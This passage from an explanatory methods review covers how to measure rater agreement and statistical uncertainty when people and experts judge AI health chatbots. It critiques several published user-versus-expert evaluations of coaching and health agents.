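Krippendorff's alpha lets the analyst choose how to measure disagreement. With squared distances, a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. Alpha can also be calculated with missing ratings and any number of raters, which helps when volunteers drop out. Krippendorff's usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.667, so a result of 0.62 would be too low even though Landis and Koch's labels call it "substantial".

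The intraclass correlation (ICC) starts from a model of where a score comes from. In the version that *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out, each rating is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the conversation, an effect of the rater and a remainder. The ICC is the share of the variance that belongs to the conversations:

ICC = V(conversations) ÷ [V(conversations) + V(raters) + V(remainder)]

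Suppose one health coach gives three conversations 5, 4 and 3, and a stricter coach gives them 4, 3 and 2. They never give the same score, but they put the conversations in the same order with the same gaps. The formula above measures absolute agreement and gives 0.67. A second kind of ICC, which leaves out V(raters), measures consistency and gives 1. Consistency is enough for comparing two agents if every coach rates both, since the strict coach marks both down. Absolute agreement is needed if an agent must average 4 to pass.

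An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which kind they used. Geijer and colleagues list the choices: whether the same people rated everything, whether they represent a wider population of raters, whether the ICC applies to one rater or the average of several, and whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots’ Responses*, a study of chatbot answers to dental patients, reports a two-way, random-effects ICC for absolute agreement, both for one evaluator and for the average of three.

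Like kappa, the ICC depends on which conversations are rated. If they are all about equally good, V(conversations) is small and the ICC is low, however careful the raters are. A pilot therefore needs a realistic range of good and bad conversations. Geijer and colleagues repeat the advice to use at least 30 items and three raters.

### Where physicians' disagreement comes from

HealthBench provides an unusually large record of physicians grading the same AI health answers. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion.

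They then divided the variation in the yes/no labels into three parts. The physician accounted for only 2.4%, so physicians differed only slightly in strictness. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are harder to meet. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Removing unusually harsh or lenient graders would therefore have done little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

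The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in quality that both physicians recognised, because the model had no term for the individual case. The study's totals allow a rough estimate of each. Disagreement on 22.5% of cases, when 77% of the verdicts are yes, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37, so two physicians share roughly 37% of the variation. The criterion explains about 16 points of that, which leaves some 21 points for real differences between answers. The other 60 or so points of the 81.8% are disagreement between physicians on a particular case.

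Even those 60 points have two sources. A physician may have a stable reason for judging a case differently from a colleague, or may have been tired or careless and would decide differently tomorrow. The two can't be separated in this data because 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. Random error could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-read borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. A new evaluation can measure random error with little extra work by mixing a few repeated conversations into each rater's queue some weeks later.

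Missing context makes disagreement much more likely. Physicians split on 28.0% of the cases that lacked context or were ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of those with no uncertainty and 13.4% of those where the only uncertainty was about the medicine itself. Physicians can evidently agree that an answer handles an open medical question well, as long as they know enough about the person asking. But missing context and ambiguity explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better case descriptions won't prevent most of it.

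Physicians also agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on the middling ones. This is partly arithmetic, since physicians necessarily disagree about an answer that only half of them pass. But Borgohain and Mariathas found a weaker version of the pattern in a further analysis meant to separate it from this effect. A pilot that contains only excellent and terrible conversations will therefore overstate the agreement to expect in the main study.

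### Agreement depends on the question

The same raters can agree almost perfectly on one question and hardly at all on another. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared answers from ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model when the study appeared, with answers from an advice centre at Hannover Medical School. Health professionals had sent the centre the 70 questions, all about drug treatment. One physician was a specialist with 23 years of experience, and the others were residents with one and four years. Alpha was 0.94 for which answer was better, 0.79 for the quality of the information, 0.49 for whether an answer contained a factual error, and −0.16 for the quality of the language.

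The alpha of 0.94 depends on how the choices are coded. Three physicians each judged 70 questions, and only three of their 210 choices favoured the chatbot. The published alpha fits a coding of each choice as "answer A" or "answer B". The researchers had put the answers in random order, so each label won about half the time. Coding the same choices as "physician" or "chatbot" makes nearly all of them identical and gives an alpha of about −0.01. Anyone who reports agreement on preferences should say how they coded them. The physicians also recognised the chatbot's answers at least 69 times out of 70, so a shared opinion of AI may have contributed to their shared preference.

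The low alpha for factual errors has a different cause. The specialist found errors in 39 of the chatbot's 70 answers, while the residents found them in 32 and 23. Some evaluators also counted omissions as errors, which a clearer definition could have prevented. Each physician seems to have used the language scale differently. The specialist's median scores were 4 for the centre and 3 for the chatbot, while the more experienced resident's were 5 for both.

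Lay people can agree well if the questions are specific, as the 17 end-users did in Heydari and colleagues' study of single answers. The precise yes/no items were probably not the only reason for their high kappa, because the two systems were also far apart on trustworthiness (96.9% against 38.7%), which makes agreement easier. The same people may not agree as well about a whole coaching conversation.

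Other studies have used as few as two raters and as many as ten. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and judged whether the model had given in to the patient. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged how correct language models' answers were and how difficult the questions were. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 single AI replies to invented mental health messages on eight five-point scales.

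| Question to the raters | Raters | Agreement | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model give in? | 2 physicians | kappa 0.94 | *SycoEval-EM* |
| Which answer is better? | 3 physicians | alpha 0.94 | Krichevsky and colleagues |
| Is the reply relevant, trustworthy and so on? (yes/no) | 17 end-users | Fleiss' kappa at least 0.68 | Heydari and colleagues |
| How correct is the answer? | 10 physicians | alpha 0.60 | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* |
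| Does the answer contain a factual error? | 3 physicians | alpha 0.49 | Krichevsky and colleagues |
| How difficult is the question? | 10 physicians | alpha 0.21 | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* |
| How severe is the potential harm? (1 to 5) | 3 psychiatrists | alpha 0.00 | Jafari and colleagues |
| How clear is the reply about the AI's limits? (1 to 5) | 3 psychiatrists | alpha −0.20 | Jafari and colleagues |

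The rows use different coefficients and materials, so small gaps between them mean nothing, but the overall pattern is fairly clear. Agreement is high when raters report whether an event happened, especially if it happened in about half of the conversations, as it did in SycoEval-EM. It is low when they have to imagine consequences or apply a personal standard. This complicates safety evaluation, because severity of harm is one of the things evaluators most want to know.

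### How many raters each conversation needs

Averaging several raters cancels some of their individual error. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much:

reliability of the average of k raters = k × ICC ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × ICC]

The ICC on the right is for a single rater. Borgohain and Mariathas quote an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians from an earlier study of medical language models. If that is a single-rater ICC, the average of three clinicians' ratings has a reliability of about 0.69, and the average of five about 0.79. Jafari and colleagues report a single-rater ICC of 0.269 over all scales. From this, the formula predicts 0.525 for three raters, which matches the value they report.

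| Single-rater ICC | 2 raters | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The first few extra raters help most. To reach a reliability of 0.80, a team needs three raters if the single-rater ICC is 0.60, six if it is 0.43, and eleven if it is 0.27. Jafari and colleagues found an ICC of 0.087 on the scale for stating the AI's limits. A team would need 42 psychiatrists to reach 0.80 on that scale, so the only sensible option is to rewrite the question.

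The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. If all five physicians share a mistaken belief, their average will be very reliable and still wrong. The formula also describes the reliability of an individual conversation's score, which matters when a team wants to find bad conversations or compare users' scores with experts' scores. A team that only wants to know which of two agents is better on average usually gains more from extra conversations than from extra raters.

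### Why 3,000 ratings are not 3,000 observations

Twenty lay readers evaluated Heydari and colleagues' complete agent and its two rivals. They produced 3,000 ratings, or 1,000 per agent, but each agent had only 50 conversations, one per persona. If an agent happened to do badly with one persona, all 20 readers rated the same bad conversation. Readers can learn a lot about that conversation from those 20 ratings, but very little about how the agent would do with another person.

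The uncertainty of an agent's average score depends on three counts:

variance of the average = V(conversations) ÷ number of conversations + V(raters) ÷ number of raters + V(remainder) ÷ number of ratings

This example uses invented but plausible variances of 0.4 for conversations, 0.1 for raters and 0.5 for the remainder, on a five-point scale. If 20 raters each read the same 50 conversations, the standard error of the mean rating is about 0.12. An analyst who treated the 1,000 ratings as independent would get 0.03, which overstates the precision almost fourfold. With the same 50 conversations, adding raters can't bring the standard error below about 0.09. If the same 20 raters instead spread their 1,000 ratings over 200 conversations, with five raters for each, the standard error falls to just under 0.09.

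A mixed model is a regression that takes these repetitions into account. For a study like this one, it could have the form:

rating = overall mean + agent + persona + conversation + rater + remainder

The agent term is the difference between agents that the study is meant to measure. The persona term accounts for some personas' problems being easier to handle, and the rater term accounts for some raters being more generous. The conversation term records how much better or worse an agent did with one persona than its average would suggest. Without that term, a lucky run of conversations can look like a real advantage.

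In the study of 50 single answers, 17 end-users also compared the two systems' answers side by side, making 850 comparisons. They preferred the more specialised agent for how it defined medical terms in 60.4% of them, with a published margin of ±1.7 points. That margin is the standard error for 850 independent comparisons, and it would put the result about six standard errors from an even split. But the comparisons were not independent, because the same people judged answers to the same 50 questions. Heydari and colleagues' mixed-model regression gave p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, so the evidence was far weaker than the margin suggests. In such studies, the mixed model's p-value is a better guide than a narrow margin calculated by counting every rating as independent.

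### Harms that nobody saw

An evaluation may find no harmful conversation at all. The rule of three gives the highest rate of harm that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 3 ÷ number of independent conversations

The rule of three gives the highest harm rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no harm in n conversations. Solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a rate very close to 3 ÷ n. After 50 conversations without harm, the true rate could still be about 6%. Having 20 people read each conversation does not lower this to 3 in 1,000, because the sample is still 50 conversations. To show that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, a team needs about 3,000 harmless ones, preferably each with a different user.

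Even these limits are optimistic, because they hold only if raters notice every harm. If raters miss half, the limit after 50 conversations is 12%. The limits also apply only to the kind of conversation in the sample. Fifty chats about sleep don't show how the agent handles chest pain, so rare and dangerous situations need a separate test that deliberately includes many of them.

### How unreliable ratings shrink a correlation

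Studies that compare users with experts often ask whether conversations that users like are also those that experts rate highly. Random error in either set of ratings weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of users' ratings × reliability of experts' ratings)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.7, the observed correlation will average 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.26. An 80% chance of a significant result then requires about 110 conversations, compared with about 30 for a correlation of 0.5.

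A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that users and experts value different things, unless the reliabilities are known. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation, but their result is open to this doubt because nearly all their physicians' safety ratings were favourable, and ratings that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything.

An analyst can reverse the formula and divide the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This works badly when the reliabilities are uncertain, and it can produce impossible values above 1. The reliability of the user's rating is also hard to estimate because only one person held the conversation, so there is no second first-person rating to compare. Analysts usually check instead whether the user answers several items on the same topic consistently, or ask the user again a few days later. Either is better than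 assuming the user's rating has no error.

### When to settle disagreements and when to report them

Many teams have raters discuss their differences and agree on a final score. This works well when one rater has missed something. If a physician overlooked the sentence where the agent recommended seeing a doctor, a colleague can point it out and the physician can correct the score. Discussion also helps during training, when disagreements show that a criterion is ambiguous and the team can still rewrite it.

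For matters of judgement, discussion can produce agreement that doesn't reflect what the raters think. Geijer and colleagues warn that a more experienced rater may have more influence on a joint score than a junior one. In the study by Krichevsky and colleagues, that might have been an advantage, because the specialist found more errors. A majority vote would have let the two residents overrule the specialist on those additional errors. Where raters' knowledge differs this much, someone should check each alleged error against a reference source rather than leave it to a vote.

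Jafari and colleagues argue that some disagreements should not be settled. After training together for 90 minutes, their three psychiatrists still disagreed systematically about how clear the replies were about the AI's limits. One gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because hardly any reminded the user that they came from an AI and not from a professional. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both positions are reasonable, and an average of the two scores represents neither. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies on suicide, where a wrong answer could do the most damage, than about replies on attention deficit disorder.

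The team's case against discussion is convincing for the value judgement, but the scale made the problem worse than necessary. Both psychiatrists would probably have given nearly the same answers to two yes/no criteria, "says that it is an AI and not a professional" and "suggests professional help", though they would still have disagreed about which matters more. The team could then have reported the two facts with high agreement and left the weighting open. Splitting a criterion this way is worth trying before concluding that experts can't agree.

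Raters sometimes appear to disagree because one of them doesn't know the answer. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared the realism of simulated patients in 41 scenarios. The gastroenterologist among them marked 22 as "comparable", mostly outside gastroenterology. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06, but agreement rose sharply in the 19 scenarios where that physician expressed a preference. A separate "outside my expertise" option would have distinguished uncertainty from a judgment that the two patients were equally realistic.

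Raters should first score alone, and the team should calculate agreement from those scores. Agreement after discussion is always high and doesn't show how another panel would judge. The published data should include both the original and the settled scores. For serious harm, Jafari and colleagues suggest treating disagreement as a reason for further review. If one of three physicians thinks a reply could have led someone to ignore a heart attack, the team should look at that conversation again even though the other two passed it. The team should also report how many conversations at least one physician flagged and how many a majority flagged.

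## Live sessions rated by the users, then by experts

The clearest way to compare users with experts is to have both judge the same conversations. Users talk with several agents and rate each one, and health professionals then rate the transcripts. When Heydari and colleagues at Google did this with a coaching agent, the professionals preferred it by a much wider margin than the users did. The researchers take this as a sign that experts notice differences users miss. That may be true, but the study is weaker evidence for it than the headline figures suggest.

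### The procedure

1. Recruit people who resemble the agent's future users, and let each of them bring or choose a problem.
2. Have each person discuss that problem with two or more agents without knowing which is which, and vary the order from person to person.
3. Collect ratings straight after each conversation.
4. Ask for a ranking of all the agents at the end.
5. Give the transcripts, without the agents' names or the users' ratings, to experts.

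Participants get better at explaining their problem during the session, and by the fifth conversation they may be tired, so the order of the agents needs balancing. With two agents, half the participants should start with each. With more agents, researchers often use a Latin square, a set of orders in which every agent takes every position equally often, such as ABC, BCA and CAB for three agents. But in these orders B comes directly after A twice and never directly after C, so if A is exhausting, B may look better than it is. Using all six possible orders solves this problem.

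Blinding is easier with experts than with live users. Tan and colleagues went further than most by hiding both the model's name and the study design from their clinicians. But they gave the clinicians only completed sessions, which excludes the conversations that users abandoned, and those are the most important ones for studying frustration.

### The coaching study

The researchers first interviewed 11 health coaches who worked in sleep, fitness and life coaching, and drew out six themes: identify the goal, listen actively, clarify the person's circumstances, empower the person, give concrete personal recommendations, and use feedback. They wrote these themes into the coaching agent's instructions and added separate prompts to decide when to make a recommendation and when to finish. The baseline was the same Gemini model with a short prompt to act as a helpful health assistant and be concise.

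Of 37 people recruited by email and word of mouth, 31 took part and were paid $70 an hour. There were 25 men and 6 women, and all but one were between 25 and 44. Each person chose a scenario and discussed it with five agents in a 90-minute session, with the order of the agents set by a Latin square. The most popular scenarios were cutting down on screen time and finding time to look after oneself. Conversations typically took eight or nine turns. After each one, the user rated 19 statements from existing questionnaires and noted whether the conversation had ended naturally or they had cut it short. At the end of the session, the user ranked the agents. Three of the 11 coaches then rated the transcripts without knowing which agent was which.

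Srinivas and colleagues reported on all five agents, and Heydari and colleagues later compared the coaching agent with the baseline in more detail. The earlier paper lists the model as Gemini 1.5 Pro and the later one as the Gemini 2.0 family, although both evidently describe the same sessions. Both models are now several generations old.

The table shows the average scores on the eight measures that users and health coaches shared, converted to percentages.

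| Measure | Users: baseline | Users: coaching agent | Health coaches: baseline | Health coaches: coaching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation flow | 64.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 78.0 |
| Motivation to change | 57.1 | 65.8 | 52.9 | 65.7 |
| Understanding and useful content | 67.4 | 74.8 | 62.3 | 75.1 |
| Handling feedback | 60.7 | 66.1 | 55.3 | 66.3 |
| Working alliance | 61.9 | 65.0 | 61.4 | 69.9 |
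| Confidence | 55.8 | 58.7 | 48.5 | 59.8 |
| Suitable, attainable goals | 68.4 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 67.0 |
| Measuring progress | 61.3 | 48.7 | 50.3 | 46.7 |

Heydari and colleagues report that the coaching agent's average advantage was 3.5% among users and 10.2% among experts. Both figures are percentage points, and the experts' figure includes ten measures that users did not rate. On the eight shared measures, the agent's advantage among experts was 9.2 points. On the original five-point scale, its average advantage was less than a fifth of a point among users and less than half a point among experts.

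Users and health coaches gave the coaching agent almost the same average score, about 66%. The coaches rated the baseline, an ordinary chatbot, lower than the users did, at 57% compared with 62%, which made the gap between the two systems wider in the coaches' ratings.

The published margins (±2.5 for users and ±1.2 for experts) reflect how much the advantage varies from one measure to another, not how much it would change with another 31 users. Some of the significance tests also look wrong. Among users, the t-statistic is 2.25 for the 11-point difference in conversation flow but 14 for the 2.4-point difference in goals. The sizes of the differences are more reliable than the p-values here.

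Both users and experts preferred the baseline's handling of progress measurement, which included clear criteria and a timeline. Heydari and colleagues suggest that the coaching agent had less room for tracking progress because it spent more of the conversation on the person's goals and circumstances. They put more emphasis on tracking in the full system they tested next.

The rankings gave a somewhat different result. Each user compared the two agents once per question, and the three health coaches made 93 comparisons in total.

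| Which agent was best at... | Coaching agent wins, users | Coaching agent wins, health coaches |
|---|---|---|
| identifying the goal | 64.5% | 66.7% |
| empathy and active listening | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| understanding circumstances | 61.3% | 72.0% |
| empowerment (encouragement and confidence) | 48.4% | 69.9% |
| personal recommendations | 61.3% | 64.5% |
| using feedback | 67.7% | 71.0% |

On four of the six questions, users and health coaches were within four points of each other. They differed widely on empowerment, where 15 of the 31 users preferred the coaching agent, while the health coaches preferred it in 65 of their 93 comparisons. The users' preference was statistically significant only for active listening, but with 31 people, a real preference could easily fail to reach significance.

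Heydari and colleagues also count natural endings as evidence of engagement. Of the 31 conversations with each system, 26 ended naturally with the coaching agent and 23 with the baseline. The difference of three is too small to mean much. Even in the most favourable case, where three users had a natural ending only with the coaching agent and none had one only with the baseline, the p-value would be 0.25.

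### How much the experts' preference proves

The three health coaches came from the panel whose interviews had produced the six themes. The agent's instructions contained those themes, and the rating form included questions about them. Health coaches had also developed nine more questions for the form. An agent that follows a panel's advice is likely to do well with members of that panel, even if other coaches would have given different advice. The coaches' ratings are therefore a reasonable check that the agent does what its designers intended, which was the stated purpose of the expert study, but they are much weaker evidence that the coaching is better.

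The experts' answers partly fit this concern. They significantly preferred the coaching agent on all six themes, but its lead on three broader questions was not significant: it won 53.8% of comparisons on the quality of its health recommendation, 59.1% on skill in motivational interviewing and 66.7% on credibility. However, the health coaches rated the coaching agent lower on progress and the two agents almost equally on clarity. Shared criteria probably explain part of their preference, and repeating the evaluation with coaches who had no earlier contact with the project would show how much.

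Blinding does little to address this. The transcripts were unlabelled, but the health coaches might well have recognised the behaviour they had said they wanted. The agents' replies also differed in length, with a median of about 70 words for the coaching agent and 44 for the baseline.

The 21.5-point gap on empowerment has a standard error of at least 10.5 points, and because it is the largest of six gaps, chance may have exaggerated it. The experts also had to guess at the answer, since the question asks which agent made the user feel more confident. When Srinivas and colleagues compared users' and experts' scores across all 155 conversations, the intraclass correlation was 0.52 for usability but only 0.18 for whether the agent made the user feel confident.

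Another of the five agents used the same prompts for timing as the coaching agent, but its instructions included much less motivational coaching. Users placed it in their top two for encouragement 61.3% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the coaching agent. The extra motivational coaching evidently did not make these users feel more encouraged.

The user ratings are also limited because a small group of mostly male volunteers under 45 can't represent everyone who might want health coaching. Most of them already knew chatbots well, which may have helped the baseline. Seven of the 24 users with moderate or extensive experience ranked the baseline first, while none of the seven with less experience did. That pattern would arise by chance about 13% of the time, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a sample with more newcomers would have preferred the coaching agent more strongly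 and agreed more closely with the experts.

Participants also had to start the same problem over with each agent, treating it as a new expert and giving their goals, preferences and constraints each time. This makes the conversations easier to compare, but it probably helps an agent that asks few questions, because the user volunteers what a better agent would have asked for. People at home often leave such details out, so the users' small preference may underestimate the benefit of a coach that asks for them.

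### The context-seeking study

Sayres and colleagues developed their question-asking agent, the Wayfinding AI, from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the unmodified model as the baseline. For their final study, published in October 2025, they recruited 130 US adults through a survey company. Participants each had a health question of their own and did not work in health care. The researchers excluded questions about mental health. Each participant spent at least three minutes with each agent, in random order, and rated six qualities after each conversation. Participants then compared the two agents on the same qualities and said which they would prefer for a future topic.

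In the separate ratings, participants were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI on five of the six qualities: helpfulness, relevant questions, tailoring, understanding of their goal, and efficiency. Ease of use did not differ significantly. When participants compared the two agents directly, they again favored the Wayfinding AI on the first four qualities but not on efficiency, and they had no clear preference about which agent to use next time. The separate ratings alone would therefore have made the Wayfinding AI's advantage look more complete. The lack of a preference for future use is especially important because that question comes closest to measuring what people would choose for themselves.

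The Wayfinding AI asked a question in 96% of its first replies, compared with about 10% for the baseline. Among the conversations that participants chose to share, those with the Wayfinding AI averaged 4.5 turns and those with the baseline 3.7. The whole difference came from conversations about the cause of a symptom, which averaged 5.0 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.3 with the baseline. On other topics, the Wayfinding AI's conversations were, if anything, shorter. Participants could have continued a conversation because they were interested or because they had difficulty getting an answer, so the turn counts are hard to interpret without the ratings.

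Three earlier rounds of interviews, with 33 people in all, were more informative than the scores. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. In the second, only one of ten directly answered the agent's questions, which were sometimes in the middle of long replies. One participant took them as rhetorical: "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about." An expert reading that transcript would have seen that the questions went unanswered, but not why. The researchers then moved the answers into a separate column so that the questions stood alone.

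Only the Wayfinding AI had this two-column layout in the final test, so the results combine the effects of the layout and the questions, as Sayres and colleagues acknowledge. Giving the baseline two columns would have helped to separate the two effects.

No clinician rated the conversations, so the study can't show whether the extra questions led to better medical information. In one sample conversation from the interviews, a participant gave a platelet count of 642,000 and later mentioned a count of 425,000 from the last appointment with a haematologist. The agent concluded that the count was rising despite treatment, and the participant then explained that it had fallen. Only the participant could have known this, and without the correction an expert reader might have accepted the agent's version.

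### HerHealthGPT and the missing order

*HerHealthGPT* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent for women's reproductive health with 30 adults, who each tried three versions. Version A was a small open model with instructions, version B was the same model after extra training on health material, and version C was B with a search tool that retrieved passages from health sources. Twenty-five participants preferred C (83.3%, 95% confidence interval 66.4% to 92.7%), two preferred B, one preferred A, and two had no preference.

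A share of 83% is impressive, but the researchers did not record the order in which people tried the versions. If most participants went from A to B to C, they tried C when they had learned how to phrase their question and remembered that conversation best. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling 30 people and does not account for any effect of order. With a record of the order, the researchers could have checked whether C also won among those who tried it first. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, had participants read pairs of chatbot conversations in balanced orders and found that order made no significant difference.

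Participants also rated the prototype as a whole instead of each version, so the ratings can't show what they liked about C. For instance, 25 of the 30 found the follow-up questions relevant, and people who preferred C gave them as a reason. Yet in a separate test with 90 messages that lacked important details, the trained model produced no clarifying questions, with or without retrieval, while the untrained model produced them for 77. The live prototype had extra checks that may have prompted more questions. Ratings for each version would have shown whether users noticed a difference.

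Albattra and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They ran no significance tests between the versions and did not record gender, so it is unclear how many participants were women, for whom the agent was designed. No clinicians rated the conversations. In the test with written messages, the trained model with retrieval recognised only one of 18 urgent messages as urgent. The labels were rough and the messages came from just three cases, but the result suggests that a popular agent can still be unsafe.

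### Frustration, accuracy and lasting change

Live sessions are most useful for detecting when an agent annoys people. In the coaching study, two of the five agents mostly asked questions and held back their advice. Users cut short 18 of 31 conversations with one of them and 22 of 31 with the other, compared with 8 for the baseline. Their comments explain why. One wrote of an agent, "It deviated from the original topic and I had to bring it back." Another felt that the conversation was one-sided because the suggestion came only at the end. When a user quits, the transcript may simply stop, so an expert can't tell whether the user was satisfied or fed up. A question asking users how the conversation ended is well worth including.

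Neither the users nor the health coaches in that study rated whether the advice was medically correct or whether the agent should have sent the person to a doctor. The coaching agent was instructed not to suggest a doctor until it had ruled out all controllable factors. That rule does little harm in a conversation about screen time, but it could be dangerous for someone whose tiredness comes from heart disease. The experts could have raised this problem in a comment box, but the scores would not have reflected it.

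A 90-minute session also can't show whether anyone changes a habit, and Heydari and colleagues acknowledge that they did no long-term study. Srinivas and colleagues found that help with setting a timeline and criteria for progress did not predict how satisfied users were, but those details matter more a week later, when the person has to follow the plan. If they help people to keep going, satisfaction scores collected at the end of the session could favour the less useful agent. Researchers could check this by contacting participants a few weeks later and asking what they had done.

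## Scripted conversations read by both groups

In a live session, every participant tells each agent something slightly different, and only that participant can give a first-person rating of the conversation. Researchers who want a more controlled comparison write the user's part in advance and have a language model or a trained actor play it. Every agent then faces the same health problems, which can include emergencies, and any number of raters can read the same text. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) similarly argues for simulation as a way to run controlled tests on a large scale without a human trial. The drawback is that the ratings apply to conversations with a simulated user, which may be a poor imitation of a real one.

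### Fifty personas and three systems

Heydari and colleagues used this method in their paper's final test, which evaluated their complete system, the Personal Health Agent. The system has specialised agents for data analysis, health knowledge and coaching, and an orchestrator that chooses which agent leads on each message and which ones assist. Before asking the user a question, the lead agent checks whether the user's data already contain the answer.

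The researchers compared this system with two simpler ones. The single-agent baseline analyses the data and searches the web by itself. The parallel baseline has the same three specialists as the new system, but runs all of them on every message and merges their answers. All three systems used Gemini 2.0 Pro.

The 50 personas, five for each of ten health profiles, came from WEAR-ME, a dataset that includes smartwatch records and blood tests. The profiles ranged from a healthy person training for a goal to people with diabetes or high blood pressure. Primary care physicians helped write each persona's background and needs. Gemini 2.0 Flash played each persona in a separate conversation with each system, ending the conversation when it judged the agent had met the persona's needs. These conversations produced 150 scripts.

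Twenty lay people familiar with wearable devices and five experts read all the scripts. Three of the experts specialised in fitness, one in nutrition and one in sports. Neither group knew which system had produced which script. The lay readers spent 500 hours on 3,000 ratings, or ten minutes per rating. The experts spent about 270 hours on 750 ratings, or nearly 22 minutes per rating. Both groups also ranked the three systems for every persona.

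| Overall ranking | New system | Parallel baseline | Single-agent baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay readers: best | 48.7% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| Lay readers: worst | 20.8% | 38.6% | 40.7% |
| Experts: best | 80.0% | 15.6% | 4.4% |
| Experts: worst | 8.0% | 25.2% | 66.8% |

Lay readers saw little difference between the two baselines, while the experts ranked the single agent last in two thirds of cases. The scores in the next table may help explain why. They are percentages for topics that both questionnaires covered.

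| Topic | Lay: single | Lay: parallel | Lay: new | Experts: single | Experts: parallel | Experts: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 82.3 | 82.7 | 85.1 | 65.2 | 70.8 | 84.8 |
| Use of personal data | 59.7 | 54.9 | 70.3 | 44.9 | 46.9 | 69.4 |
| Interpretation of data | 69.1 | 64.8 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 77.2 |
| Suggestions based on data | 74.1 | 73.7 | 79.2 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 69.7 |
| Empowerment | 84.1 | 84.0 | 86.3 | 48.9 | 59.2 | 81.2 |

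End users and clinical experts gave the new system almost the same overall score, about 85%. The experts preferred it more strongly because they rated the baselines lower, as they did in the live coaching study.

The experts' complaints were mainly about coaching. The new system's biggest lead over the single agent was in asking clarifying questions (39 points), followed by empowerment (32) and understanding and engagement (31). Its smallest lead was in the accuracy of the health information, 87.4% against 81.8%. Heydari and colleagues suggest that the baselines' answers were more likely to be shallow, imprecise or inaccurate, but the scores support "shallow" much better than "inaccurate". One expert called the single agent "purely transactional" and said the parallel system had good suggestions but "failed to ask the client first".

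### Two groups of readers

In the coaching study, users took part in the conversations and health coaches only read them, so either expertise or participation could have explained their disagreement. In the 50-persona test, the gap was wider even though neither group took part, so a gap can appear without participation.

Careless rating by the lay readers is also an unlikely explanation, because they agreed with each other more closely than the experts did. The single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.81 to 0.89 for lay readers and 0.55 to 0.69 for experts. The published margin of ±1.5 points for the 48.7% understates the uncertainty, since there were only 50 personas and the standard error could be as high as 7 points. But a 31-point difference between two groups who read the same scripts is too large to dismiss as chance.

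Expertise is one remaining explanation for the gap, but the two groups also had different instructions and questions. The lay readers' instructions began "Now, you will become the user!" and asked how each turn made them feel. The experts' instructions told them to look critically at what the agent contributed. On empowerment, lay readers rated whether the agent had helped them to talk about changing their behaviour and to feel confident, while experts rated whether it let the user take charge. An agent that hands over a clear plan could score well on the lay items and badly on the expert one, even if both groups agreed about what it did. A second lay group using the experts' form would have shown how much of the gap came from the wording.

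The lay ratings are also weak evidence about what users would experience. A reader without diabetes had to guess what someone with diabetes would want from the conversation. The persona document listed the user's needs, which made this easier, but real users often can't state their needs so clearly.

Participants who read scripted conversations also didn't have to wait for replies. The new system took 205 seconds on average to reply, the parallel baseline 244 and the single agent 36. Over eight replies, a user would wait about 27 minutes for the new system and 5 minutes for the single agent. Many people would give up, and the 48.7% result might not hold in a test with real delays. It is best interpreted as a preference for the new system's text.

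Neither group checked the numbers, because both were told to ignore small differences in them. They were also told that the data in the persona document might not match the conversation. The lack of checking matters because the new system's clearest advantage among lay readers was its use of personal data. Heydari and colleagues did test the data agent's analysis plans and code separately.

The experts' professions limit the safety findings. The experts rated whether responses were clinically sound and whether the agent had dealt properly with warning signs, where the new system scored 81.4%. Specialists in fitness, nutrition and sports can judge a training plan, but they are not the right people to certify advice for someone with high blood pressure. Five physicians took part in a different test in the paper, on how well the health knowledge agent interpreted data for 30 personas, but they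 did not read these conversations.

### Patient actors and the clinical examination

Medical schools have long tested students with objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which the candidate moves between timed stations and meets a trained actor with a prepared case at each one. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* about Google's AMIE, examiners use both a checklist for the case and an overall assessment because a conversation can go well in more than one way.

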